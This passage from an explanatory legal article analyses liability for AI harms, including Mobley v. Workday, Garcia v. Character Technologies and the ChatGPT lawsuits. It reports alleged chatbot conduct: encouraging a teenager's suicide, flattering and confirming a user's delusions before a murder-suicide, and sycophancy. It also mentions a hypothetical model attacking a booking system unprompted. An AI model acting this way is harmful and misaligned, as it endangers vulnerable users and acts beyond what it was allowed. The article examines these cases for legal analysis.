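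She also compared Workday with a pension administrator that was held liable in an older case, as the employer's agent, for calculating benefits from tables that favoured men. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

The theory does not cover all software. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its program played no part in deciding whom to hire. The maker of a general-purpose model falls somewhere between the spreadsheet company and Workday. Its model may score the applicants, which is more than a spreadsheet does, but the employer gave the hiring function to the vendor and may never have heard of the model developer. Workday supplies the finished tools, so the case will probably not settle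 how far up the supply chain a company can be and still count as an agent.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. The claims of disparate impact, which do not require intent, went ahead.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025, Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* allowed Mobley to invite others to join his age claim. The group covers people aged forty or over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and whom its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened. People have to opt in to a *collective action* like this one, whereas most class actions for damages include everyone who does not opt out.

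Workday objected that employers use its tools differently and applicants have different qualifications. It also said it did not recommend anyone, but Lin pointed out that its Candidate Skills Match tool labels applicants "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The question of whether that system disadvantages people over forty has the same answer for the whole group, even if some members would not have got the job anyway. Workday suggested that the group might contain hundreds of millions of people, and Lin answered that the alleged scale of the discrimination was no reason not to tell people about the case.

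This decision was preliminary, and its significance was easy to overstate. At this stage a judge looks mainly at the allegations, and the only consequence is that potential members of the group receive a notice. Once both sides have gathered evidence, the company can ask the judge to break up the group.

Mobley then added three more named claimants, along with claims of sex discrimination and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Lin's ruling on June 22, 2026 let most of the California claims proceed, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Workday had argued that an agent's liability should depend on whether its customers were liable, but Lin held that under California law an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring. Without that holding, the applicants would have to prove a separate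 case against each employer before they could hold Workday liable.

Lin also held that the California statute can apply to people who live and apply for jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. A vendor could therefore be liable under one state's law to applicants across the country. She let one claimant pursue the argument that the software infers illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory based on Workday's use of the tools to hire its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without the court's permission.

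### What remains undecided

No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone or that Workday acted as an agent. The rulings so far mean that the allegations, if true, would be enough to make Workday liable. Workday denies them, and a spokesperson told ITPro that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" (*'The claims in the suit are false'*).

In September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to certify classes that could include millions of people. Their experts found that Black applicants' rejection rates differed from the expected rates by more than 18 standard deviations, and women's by more than 15, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Differences that many standard deviations wide are almost certainly not due to chance, but these figures do not measure the size of the gap in rejection rates. With a million applications from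 each of two groups, rejection rates of 90.0% and 90.8% would differ by about 19 standard deviations. Even a gap that small might deprive thousands of people of an interview. The court would need the actual rates to judge how much harm the tools did, and it would also need some explanation of what caused the gap.

In its reply, filed on November 10, Workday asked Lin to refuse the classes and break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The case concerns three features. One matches skills to a job posting, one grades applications and one searches for past applicants. Workday says most customers never used the skills-matching feature. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company also argues that two different companies built the features, that customers configure them differently, and that there is no evidence that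 the tools scored most of the 15,000 people.

Workday also points out that the applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This point is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. It would be more useful to compare how older and younger applicants fared at employers with and without the features, but the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data their lawyers obtained do not include it.

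The gap in the data is an example of the problem of many hands. The applicants had asked for Workday's customers' records, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, refused to order Workday to produce them because the company has no legal right to demand them from its customers. Some of the outside organisations the applicants had subpoenaed said the applicants should get the data from Workday. Beeler also ruled that Workday's own tests for bias were confidential legal advice, since its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to advise it. Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests for bias without showing the applicants what it found. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, advise other companies to run their tests through lawyers to get the same confidentiality.

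The age claim is also vulnerable because courts disagree on whether job applicants, and not only existing employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Lin ruled in March 2026 that they can, but two federal appeals courts have held otherwise, and their rulings bind judges in places such as Chicago and Atlanta. Workday asked to appeal this question immediately, but Lin refused because an appeal would not end the case sooner, as Mealey's reported in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). A higher court could still reject the age claim years from now.

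Lin has scheduled a hearing for March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the group bringing the age claims, its members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). But few people would pay for an expert analysis of hiring software over one lost job, so her decision on the group may matter more to most of the 15,000 than any ruling on agency.

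### When the deployer pays

In the far simpler Air Canada case, the airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after booking, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$800.

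The passenger had dealt only with Air Canada, and he could show the tribunal the false statement its website had given him, so he did not need to find out who had built the chatbot. If a supplier was at fault, Air Canada could pursue it separately. This is usually the best arrangement for the injured person, because the deployer is the company they can identify.

It works badly for hiring software. A single rejection proves almost nothing, and a pattern may appear only across many employers, so an applicant who sues one of them may be unable to show that the tool treats older people worse. Montgomery notices that the two companies made opposite excuses. Air Canada blamed the software, and Workday says humans made the decisions. Both excuses would move responsibility away from the company, but Workday's is not absurd, because the scores did no harm if employers ignored them. The court can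 settle whether they did by looking at how recruiters used the tools.

### How contracts move the cost

Companies in the chain usually agree in advance who will bear the cost of a claim. A *liability cap* limits how much one company can recover from the other. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover the other company's losses. Neither binds the applicant, who is not a party to the agreement between the vendor and the employer, but together they can determine which company ends up paying her.

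An article on Mondaq about AI vendors gives the example of an employer that pays $100,000 a year for screening software under a contract that caps the vendor's liability at 12 months' fees. If the software is biased and applicants sue the employer, with claims costing $2 million, the employer can recover at most $100,000 from the vendor and has to bear the other $1.9 million. If the applicants sue the vendor instead, and the employer has promised to indemnify it, the employer may have to pay the full $2 million. In both cases, the vendor that designed the software loses at most one year's fees from that customer.

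The employer may be unable to find out what went wrong, because such contracts often give customers little access to test results. A vendor with so little at stake also has less reason to test carefully.

Contracts matter more because American discrimination law gives defendants few other ways to split damages. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an airline liable for underpaying women could not require the unions that had negotiated the wages to pay part of what it owed. By the same reasoning, a vendor that loses a federal discrimination case probably cannot make employers share the cost unless they have agreed to.

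Colorado's 2026 act voids an indemnity that protects a developer or deployer from damages for its own part in using decision software in breach of the state's discrimination laws. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* quotes the clause, which also covers other terms that have the same effect. In the $2 million example, the vendor could no longer pass damages for its own discrimination to the employer.

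The rule is less clear about liability caps. A vendor could argue that a cap limits only what it owes a customer and doesn't protect it from applicants' claims. The employer could reply that a $100,000 cap on a $2 million loss effectively holds the vendor harmless. No court has ruled on this, since the act applies only from January 2027. Caps may matter less in Colorado than elsewhere, because the act requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer, so the employer should have less of the vendor's share to recover. The rule also covers only discrimination, so if the drug-dosing app injures a patient, the companies can still shift the cost by contract as far as ordinary law allows.

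### Dividing $10 million when the vendor is bankrupt

Suppose a court awards an injured person $10 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the vendor, 30% to the deployer and 20% to the model developer. The vendor is insolvent and pays nothing.

Under *several liability*, each company owes only its own share. The deployer pays $3 million and the model developer $2 million, so the victim receives $5 million and bears the vendor's half of the loss.

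Under *joint and several liability*, each company owes the victim the full amount, and the companies divide the cost among themselves afterwards. The victim can collect all $10 million from the model developer, which is probably the richest, and the developer can then claim part of it back from the deployer. If the law spreads the vendor's missing $5 million in proportion to the other two companies' fault, the deployer takes on $3 million of it and the developer $2 million. In total, the deployer pays $6 million and the developer $4 million.

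Some states mix the two rules. In California, defendants in most injury cases are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If $6 million of the award is for economic losses, the victim receives all of that and half of the remaining $4 million.

| Rule | Deployer pays | Model developer pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
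| Several | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| California's mixture | $4.8 million | $3.2 million | $8 million |
| Joint and several | $6 million | $4 million | $10 million |

Model developers can fairly complain about the bottom row, where the developer has 20% of the fault but pays 40% of the damages. If the deployer went bankrupt too, the developer would pay everything. But under several liability, the victim bears the bankrupt vendor's share despite having done nothing wrong. The deployer chose its vendor and could have checked its finances or required it to carry insurance. A model developer with a hundred thousand customers cannot examine each of them, though it could demand proof of insurance from those building medical or hiring products. The victim could do none of this, which seems a good reason to prefer joint liability, at least for serious injuries.

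Joint liability would also change how companies behave before any accident. Under several liability, a large company can reduce its exposure by leaving the riskiest work to a small vendor with few assets. Joint liability makes this much less attractive, because the large company pays if the vendor cannot.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

These rules determine who pays after a court has assigned fault, but not how the court should assign it. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the cost on the party that could have avoided the harm most cheaply. That party has a reason to act whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

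The developer of the model that marks down CVs with earlier graduation dates could, for example, find and correct the fault once for $2 million. If it does not, 300 vendors would each have to spend $40,000 working around the fault, or $12 million in total. If the vendors also do nothing, 20,000 employers would each have to spend $5,000 on checks, or $100 million in total. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic for any fault that spreads from one model into many products. Under Calabresi's principle, the developer should pay for it.

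In practice, it matters where the law first puts the cost, although in theory it might not. If vendors were liable, they could pay the developer to correct the model, since $2 million is much less than $12 million, but 300 vendors would struggle to organise this because each would hope that the others would pay. A small vendor also normally has to accept a large developer's standard terms.

The developer's best objection to liability is that it cannot foresee every use of its model. A general-purpose model may write poetry, sort invoices and screen applicants for accounting jobs at the same time. If the developer were liable for everything customers do with the model, it would have to raise prices for all of them to cover the riskiest, or forbid its use in whole fields such as medicine, where some uses would have saved lives. The vendor chose the use, knows far more about it and takes the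 profit from it. The vendor can also prevent faults that arise from its own product's design at the lowest cost. For example, no test of the underlying model would reveal that the vendor's scoring formula deducts ten points for a gap in employment.

But a company can foresee a kind of use without foreseeing each customer's product. Any developer selling a language model in 2026 knows that people will use it to assess CVs, but could not be expected to predict that a vendor would use the model to judge applicants' honesty from their handwriting. Courts draw a similar line in ordinary accident cases, where a defendant usually has to foresee the general type of harm but not the exact way it came about.

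A court could often tell the two kinds of fault apart by having an expert give the model pairs of CVs that differ only in graduation date, first through the vendor's product and then directly, with plain instructions. If the older graduate scores lower both times, the fault probably lies in the model, and the developer should bear most of the cost. If the difference appears only in the product, the vendor should bear most of it. In either case, an employer that kept using the scores after a clear warning should pay a share.

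Colorado's limit on developers' liability comes close to this division, but the act's exemption for component makers who don't know how their components are used rewards a model developer for never asking what its customers do. A better test would be whether the developer should have known about the use, given what it could see of its customers' business and how common the use had become.

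## What a claimant must prove in an American court

A claimant who has chosen which company to sue must prove that it is liable to her. A person who blames a chatbot for an injury usually brings a *tort* claim, a civil claim for wrongful harm under state law. A rejected job applicant relies on discrimination statutes, which require different evidence.

A tort claimant can argue negligence, strict liability for a defective product, or both. For negligence, she must show that the company owed her a duty of care and that its carelessness harmed her. For strict product liability, she doesn't have to show carelessness, but she must show that the software is a product, that it was defective and that the defect harmed her. (Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, is a separate rule.) Even if she proves her claim, the company may argue that a federal statute or the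 First Amendment bars it.

What a ruling establishes depends on the stage of the case. A defendant usually begins with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. If the case survives, both sides gather evidence, and the judge can still end it by *summary judgment* if no reasonable jury could find for the claimant. The best-known American ruling on a chatbot decided a motion to dismiss, so it does not establish that anyone did anything wrong.

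### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals, and Sewell mostly used ones based on *Game of Thrones*. By his mother's account, he fell in love with one of them, withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the chatbot what it would think if he came home to it right then. It encouraged him to, and he died by suicide soon afterwards.

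Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of Garcia's claims go ahead, including those for product liability, negligence, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment. Conway rejected the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because Garcia was not present to witness the conduct she complained of.

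The claims against Google matter to any company that builds models for others. Shazeer and De Freitas developed a language model called LaMDA at Google. In 2021 Google declined to release it, citing the company's safety and fairness policies. They left to found Character Technologies. Google began supplying the new company with cloud computing in 2023, and in August 2024 it rehired both men as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

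Garcia argued that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Conway held that this argument would fail if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and supplied specialised chips without which the app could not have existed. If true, these allegations were enough to show that Google had substantially participated in building the product.

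Conway also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia alleged that Google's staff had reported dangers in the underlying model, and that Google had tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies. Conway contrasted these allegations with a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for helping terrorists, who had used the same service as everyone else.

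In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman worries that any developer that lets others build on its model could now be strictly liable for what they build. The order is narrower, because Judge Conway relied on an unusually close relationship between Google and Character AI. She also cited a case in which a company that designed car seats with the carmaker was still not responsible for the car. A developer that only sells general access to its model looks more like the seat maker. Goldman is more convincing when he says that the facts might have looked different later in the case. Google may have dealt with the dangers after 2021, but Conway could not consider evidence of that on a motion to dismiss.

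The evidence never came before a jury. A court filing on January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the remaining defendants, including Google. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that they also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. No court found any of them liable. Character.AI has since gone bankrupt (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

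### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability developed around objects such as cars and water heaters, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to words. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the ideas in an encyclopedia of mushrooms were not a product, in a case brought by two people who had relied on the book, eaten the wrong mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court distinguished earlier cases in which courts had treated inaccurate aviation charts as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, much like a compass. It added that software that fails to work as designed might be a product too.

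A chatbot resembles both the book and the chart. Someone who asks about mushrooms gets text, as a reader of the encyclopedia would. But the company has also built software that determines what to ask next, what to store and when to stop.

Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia's complaints about missing age checks, the lack of any way to exclude indecent content and the chatbots' human mannerisms concerned design, while those about sexual conversations and remarks on suicide concerned content. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

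Lawyers disagree about how much this settled. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says Conway determined that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The second reading is safer, because Conway classified the claims to let them proceed, before anyone had produced evidence about how the app worked, and a federal trial judge's view does not bind other courts.

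OpenAI told a federal court in November 2026 that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service and not a static, tangible "product", according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The argument has some merit because the software runs on OpenAI's computers, changes often and answers each user differently. But OpenAI's work is much closer to making cars than to giving legal advice, because it designs one system and distributes it to hundreds of millions of people who cannot inspect it.

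A ruling for OpenAI on this point would end the product claims. The National Law Review expects it to decide the whole case, but a claimant can allege negligence whether a product or a service hurt her. She would then have to prove that the company was careless, which usually means obtaining internal documents about what its staff knew and decided.

### Defective designs and missing warnings

A *design defect* is a flaw in a product's design that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Courts mainly use two tests. Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the *risk-benefit test*, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and the central question is usually whether the company could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. California lets claimants use either test. If they use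 the second and show that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In many other states, the claimant must prove that the risks outweigh the benefits.

Lawyers for the families suing over ChatGPT object to several of its features in their request to bring the cases together, published with the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). They list a memory that stored intimate details, mannerisms meant to convey human empathy, and *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. They also say that the chatbot kept conversations going and was available at any hour, so that it could replace human relationships.

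On consumer expectations, the families can argue that no ordinary user expects a homework helper to encourage suicide. OpenAI can reply that people do not yet have settled expectations of such a new technology, and that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. This reply seems weak for the worst conversations, though it is better for those in which the chatbot was merely too agreeable.

The risk-benefit test requires more detail. Suppose the families propose that the chatbot end any conversation about suicide and give the number of a crisis line. This would also cut off nurses, novelists and bereaved parents. If it ended a million conversations a year and 1,000 of them involved somebody in real danger, 99.9% of the interruptions would be unnecessary. A jury might still find the safeguard worthwhile, because an unnecessary interruption does very little harm. But OpenAI could argue that ending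 the conversation would leave some of the people in danger worse off, and both sides would need expert evidence on that.

A company's own conduct can show that a safer design was possible. Bowen Wan's parents point out that OpenAI had already given its models a firm rule against reproducing copyrighted text. Character.AI announced in late 2025 that it would stop open-ended conversations with under-18s. In federal court, a claimant cannot use a later safety improvement like this to prove that the earlier design was defective, because allowing it would discourage companies from making improvements. But she can use it to show that a safer design was feasible, if the company disputes that.

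A product with an acceptable design can still be defective if the company doesn't warn people about a danger. The claimant must show that a warning would have prevented the harm. In Garcia's case, the defendants argued that she had not claimed to monitor her son's technology or read the warnings that came with software. Conway knew of no rule that required her to claim either. For the moment, it was enough that Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger. Goldman asks whether Garcia would have seen a warning, since her son was the one using the app, and she would have had to answer that at trial.

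The type of harm also matters. In December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed claims that the design of DraftKings, a gambling app, had made people addicted. According to Mondaq, the court held that product liability under New York law requires a physical injury. Someone who suffered months of delusion and debt because of a chatbot might therefore have a claim in one state but not in another.

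### Section 230 and the Los Angeles verdict

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook.

In chatbot cases, the dispute is over who provided the information. Claimants say the company's own model wrote the harmful words, and the company can answer that the model assembled them from other people's writing and the user's prompts. Most lawyers seem to think the claimants have the better argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated text, and the National Law Review calls the defence highly unlikely to succeed. Conway's order does not discuss the defence.

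Social media companies have a much stronger claim to protection than chatbot companies, because their users write the posts. A verdict against two of them in Los Angeles therefore matters for chatbots. A young woman said that features such as endless scrolling, recommendations and notifications had addicted her to Instagram and YouTube as a child, and that this had damaged her mental health. On March 25, 2026, a jury found Instagram's owner, Meta, and YouTube's owner, Google, negligent and awarded her $6 million.

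To avoid Section 230, the plaintiff's lawyers had to separate the design of the apps from what people posted on them. She could recover damages if endless scrolling and constant notifications would have kept her on the app whatever the videos showed, but not for being upset by a particular video. Judge Carolyn Kuhl repeatedly told the jury not to consider content.

Meta and Google asked for a new trial, arguing that Section 230 protected them. Judge Kuhl refused on June 9, holding that the statute does not cover the companies' own design choices. She found "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed the claimant regardless of its content (CNA, *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*). Both companies said they would appeal. They also rely on the First Amendment, so an appeal could decide whether the distinction between design and content is valid.

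The sum is small for either company, but this was the first of a series of test trials. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* reports more than 3,300 similar cases in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court. If every state case were worth $6 million, the total would be nearly $20 billion. Many are surely worth less, or nothing, but potential liability on that scale gives a company good reason to settle.

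YouTube settled with the boy whose case was due for the second trial, according to Claims Journal's *Google's YouTube Settles Case Over Social Media Harm to Children* (2026). Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta did the same during jury selection, which left Snap as the only defendant. Settlements compensate the people who sue but don't resolve the uncertainty in the law.

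Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot than on Instagram. Anyone can see that Instagram scrolls endlessly without reading a post, but seeing that ChatGPT is sycophantic requires reading what it writes, and the flattery is both a design choice and the content of the conversation. Missing age checks, a long memory and the lack of a cut-off are easier to treat purely as design, so lawyers who want to follow the Los Angeles example would do well to concentrate on those. They may not need the distinction for Section 230 if judges agree that a chatbot's words are the company's own, but they would still need it for the First Amendment.

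### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

Character Technologies' main defence was that the First Amendment gave its users a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* finds plenty of support for this defence in earlier suits that judges dismissed, which blamed a suicide or a killing on the speech of media and technology companies.

Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once relied on the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". In her view, speech has to express something, and the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together express anything. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question, raised about social media, of whether any human being has made an expressive choice if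 a company hands decisions to a language model.

Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong, because speech consists of stringing words together. He would have asked who the speaker was. The free-speech organisation FIRE urged Conway to let the defendants appeal at once. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that early decisions about new technology shape later ones and that delay would discourage lawful expression. The case settled without an appeals court deciding the question.

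Goldman is probably right that a chatbot's words are speech, but that would not settle whether a claimant can sue over them. A doctor who carelessly tells a patient to stop taking her seizure medicine is also speaking, and the patient can still sue. Courts treat that advice as professional conduct, while they protect someone who writes a bad medical book. Chatbots don't fit neatly into either category, because they give individual advice, as a doctor does, but have no licence to practise. Most claims based on a chatbot's words will fail if judges see it as an author, but many could succeed if they see it as an adviser.

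Goldman also rejects suing over design as a way around the problem. He argues that an app's design is part of its maker's expression, and that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks if the First Amendment forbids the government to require them. A month after he wrote, the Supreme Court weakened the second argument by upholding a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check ages. But an Illinois court has used reasoning like his first argument to reject claims that the gaming platform Roblox is addictive, so the Los Angeles verdict represents one side of a split among courts.

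### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

A claimant must prove two kinds of causation. *Factual causation* means the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct. *Legal causation*, or proximate cause, means the conduct and the harm are connected closely enough that it is fair to hold the defendant responsible.

Courts traditionally regarded suicide as the dead person's own decision, which broke the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the death. But a hospital or jail that has custody of someone must take care to prevent suicide. In California, under the 1960 appeals court decision *Tate v. Canonica*, a defendant can be liable if its negligence caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse to commit suicide. Many courts now also ask whether the suicide was foreseeable.

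Conway had to decide whether Character Technologies owed Sewell a duty. Garcia accepted that the company did not have custody of him, but Conway found a duty under a broader Florida rule, which applies to anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and is in a position to control it. Garcia had repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew the risks before they released the app.

Some of the ChatGPT families use a criminal statute instead. California makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide, and a company that breaks a safety law can be negligent for that reason alone (*negligence per se*). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of the first eight cases rely on this statute. It will be hard to prove that any encouragement was deliberate, because although a chatbot may have encouraged someone, the families would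 have to connect this to something that people at OpenAI intended.

Factual causation is hard to prove because people who talk to a chatbot about suicide are often already at risk. Suppose that, among 10,000 people with the same history, 10 would die in a year without the chatbot and 15 with it. The chatbot would have caused five of the 15 deaths, but the odds would be two to one that any one of the 15 people would have died anyway. Statistics like these could not meet the civil standard of proof, which requires the family to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death. The family would have to show from the person's conversations that this death was one of the five.

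The conversations usually still exist, so lawyers for a family suing OpenAI can often read every message, whereas the accountant's lawyer may never learn why she scored 31. The record can help the company as well as claimants. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, six of them at a school. OpenAI's safety system had flagged conversations about gun violence, and the company had closed the account in June 2025 without telling the police. Relatives, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have brought 41 suits in California. According to Infobae, OpenAI answers that the killer's use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

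The Tumbler Ridge claimants also have to show that OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. People normally have no legal duty to prevent someone else's crime. California makes an exception for psychotherapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person, and one claimant, whose wife was killed, wants to apply that rule to OpenAI. OpenAI says that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The claimants' better argument may be that the company had already examined the threat. They allege that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended calling the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for doing so.

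The same conversations can also raise two separate questions of causation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate as a duplicate. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he refused in April 2026 because a chatbot could encourage self-harm without encouraging violence towards others, or the reverse. He did not decide whether either claim was true.

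California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the hypothetical hospital case, the developer could not escape liability by pointing out that nobody had told its model to attack the booking system.

But the law allows every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The developer could argue that no careful company would have foreseen such an attack. That argument may come close to the forbidden defence, because the more independently a model acts, the harder it is to foresee what it will do. Judges will have to distinguish "the model did it, so we are not responsible" from "we took every sensible precaution and could not have known".

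### Where the cases against OpenAI stand

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy in San Francisco granted a request to coordinate 12 California cases about ChatGPT. Five of the eight cases in the original request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Coordination lets one judge handle the evidence and legal arguments that the cases share, but does not decide who is right. Murphy also paused the cases until that judge was appointed. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in these cases as a "software based service", so the question of whether it is legally a product is likely to come up early.

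In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced further suits, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. It expects them to join the coordinated cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the proceedings at the start of December, when the families were still waiting for an answer on whether OpenAI is liable.

OpenAI has asked federal judges to dismiss suits over two mass shootings. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, a hearing on December 17 will consider whether the cases belong in British Columbia instead. In the suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that a chatbot's maker is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). After the claimants revised their complaints, OpenAI asked for dismissal again in late November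 (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October may have an easier task than the families, because a state that seeks penalties for deceptive advertising generally does not have to prove that the deception caused a particular death. It compares what the company said with what it knew. Each state filed in its own courts, and their main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June. This approach has already worked in New Mexico, where jurors decided in 2026 that Meta had misled people about how safe its platforms were for children and told it to pay $375 million, as Legal Reader reports.

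The states also apply these consumer laws to frontier models, and Iowa has brought a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. But a deception claim requires a misleading statement by the company, so a developer that promised nothing about its tests would be much harder to sue this way.

### Proving discrimination

The accountant can prove discrimination in two ways, neither of which requires her to show that the screening software was a defective product. One is to prove that somebody meant to treat her worse because of her age, which is very hard when a computer produced the score. The other is to prove disparate impact, which starts with a comparison of groups. Most of *Mobley v. Workday* depends on this second theory.

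Suppose 12% of applicants over forty pass the software's screen, compared with 20% of younger applicants. The impact ratio, which New York City's audits use, is 12 divided by 20, or 0.6. Under the *four-fifths rule*, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of a disparate impact. To meet the rule, the older group would have needed a pass rate of at least 16%. The agencies wrote the rule for race, sex and ethnicity, but experts and courts sometimes use it for age too.

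The rule is only a rough guide because it ignores the number of applicants. Courts therefore also consider whether the gap could be due to chance, and usually want a difference of at least two or three standard deviations.

| Applicants in each group | Older applicants who pass | Younger applicants who pass | Ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 (12%) | 10 (20%) | 0.6 | 1.1 |
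| 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 200 (20%) | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 92,000 (9.2%) | 100,000 (10%) | 0.92 | 19 |

The first employer fails the four-fifths rule, but chance could easily explain the difference. The second shows a disparity on both measures. The software in the third row, which has the same rates as the earlier illustration for *Mobley v. Workday*, satisfies the four-fifths rule even though chance cannot explain the gap. A vendor that advertises a ratio above 0.8 has therefore not shown that its product is fair, especially if it serves millions of applicants.

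The claimant must also identify the practice that causes the gap. Older applicants might pass less often because the employer requires a recent qualification, not because of the scoring model. Under Title VII, the main federal law on race and sex discrimination in employment, claimants can treat the whole process as one practice if they show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. That could help them challenge software that combines hundreds of signals into one number.

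Once the claimant has proved an impact, the employer can try to justify the practice. In race and sex cases, the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The usual evidence is a *validation study*, which tests whether people with high scores do the job better. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally useful method with less discriminatory effects. For example, she might show that removing graduation dates from CVs makes the scores fairer without making them less accurate.

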